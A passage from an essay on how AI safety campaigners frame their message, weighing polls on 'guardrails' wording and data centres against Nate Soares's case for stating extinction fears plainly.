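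The demand can also mention catastrophe. The standards that 78% supported had to stop people from using AI to create biological weapons and stop AI from "evading human control." Loss of control is the danger that most people who fear extinction have in mind, though it isn't a forecast of extinction. A parent who supported those standards would have less reason to feel misled when she learned what the group's founders worry about.

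*AI Principles* also suggests that combining several concerns doesn't reduce support. Respondents first compared five pairs of opposing statements on separate themes, including human control, monopolies and children's relationships with chatbots. Between 69% and 77% preferred the more cautious statement. When one statement combined most of the themes, 80% preferred it. The combined question came last, after people had already chosen the cautious side several times, so the order may explain the increase, but there's no sign that combining the themes lowered support.

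Broad wording united people less when they had a concrete alternative close to home. When the AI Policy Institute asked about local data centres, voters preferred allowing them with guardrails to banning them by only 47% to 38%. Those guardrails even included protections such as retraining for workers. People near a planned data centre may care about noise or electricity bills, which safety tests on AI models won't affect.

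People punish vagueness more on issues they care about, and 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expect AI to become a more important political issue. So "guardrails" will probably (70%) work less well over time as a complete answer. It can still be a good name for a list of specific rules.

### Saying plainly what one most fears

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks campaigners are far too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who fear extinction should say so loudly and often, even when they work in policy. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker treats an idea as shameful and will then do the same.

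Soares also thinks that softened concerns sound suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One person who helped write it concluded that it was slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite, because someone who really believed that AI might kill everybody would hardly ask for annual reports. He thinks politicians therefore understood the bill as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that regulation would put the United States behind China.

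Soares admits that the veto fits both accounts. A stronger bill would have given its opponents more to attack, and it's hard to see which of them it would have won over. Even so, he has a good point that the remedy should match the danger, because a campaign that warns of extinction but asks only for a yearly form gives people reason to question what it really wants.

His other evidence is the reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment before publication. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also describes a dinner where other guests cautiously mentioned to an elected official that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and talked about superintelligence wiping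 people out.

This is decent evidence that some officials and experts are more open to the argument than campaigners assume, but weak evidence about everyone else. Soares chose whom to approach, and he acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly, which suggests they expected a public endorsement to hurt them.

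The message tests suggest the opposite for the general public. Those results don't refute Soares, because a voter who sees one sentence in a survey is a very different listener from an official who has read about AI for years. Speaking plainly is probably better with officials who already know what a group believes (75%). They would notice if the group left out its main concern, and the Dutch students' ratings suggest officials might then think it less honest.

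A group can also be open about a belief without leading with it. It can state on its website and in every long speech that it fears extinction, and still devote most of a leaflet to jobs and children. It will lose some people who find the fear absurd. But a parent who looks the group up won't find anything it tried to hide, and an opponent who reads out its speech on extinction will only repeat what the group already tells everyone.
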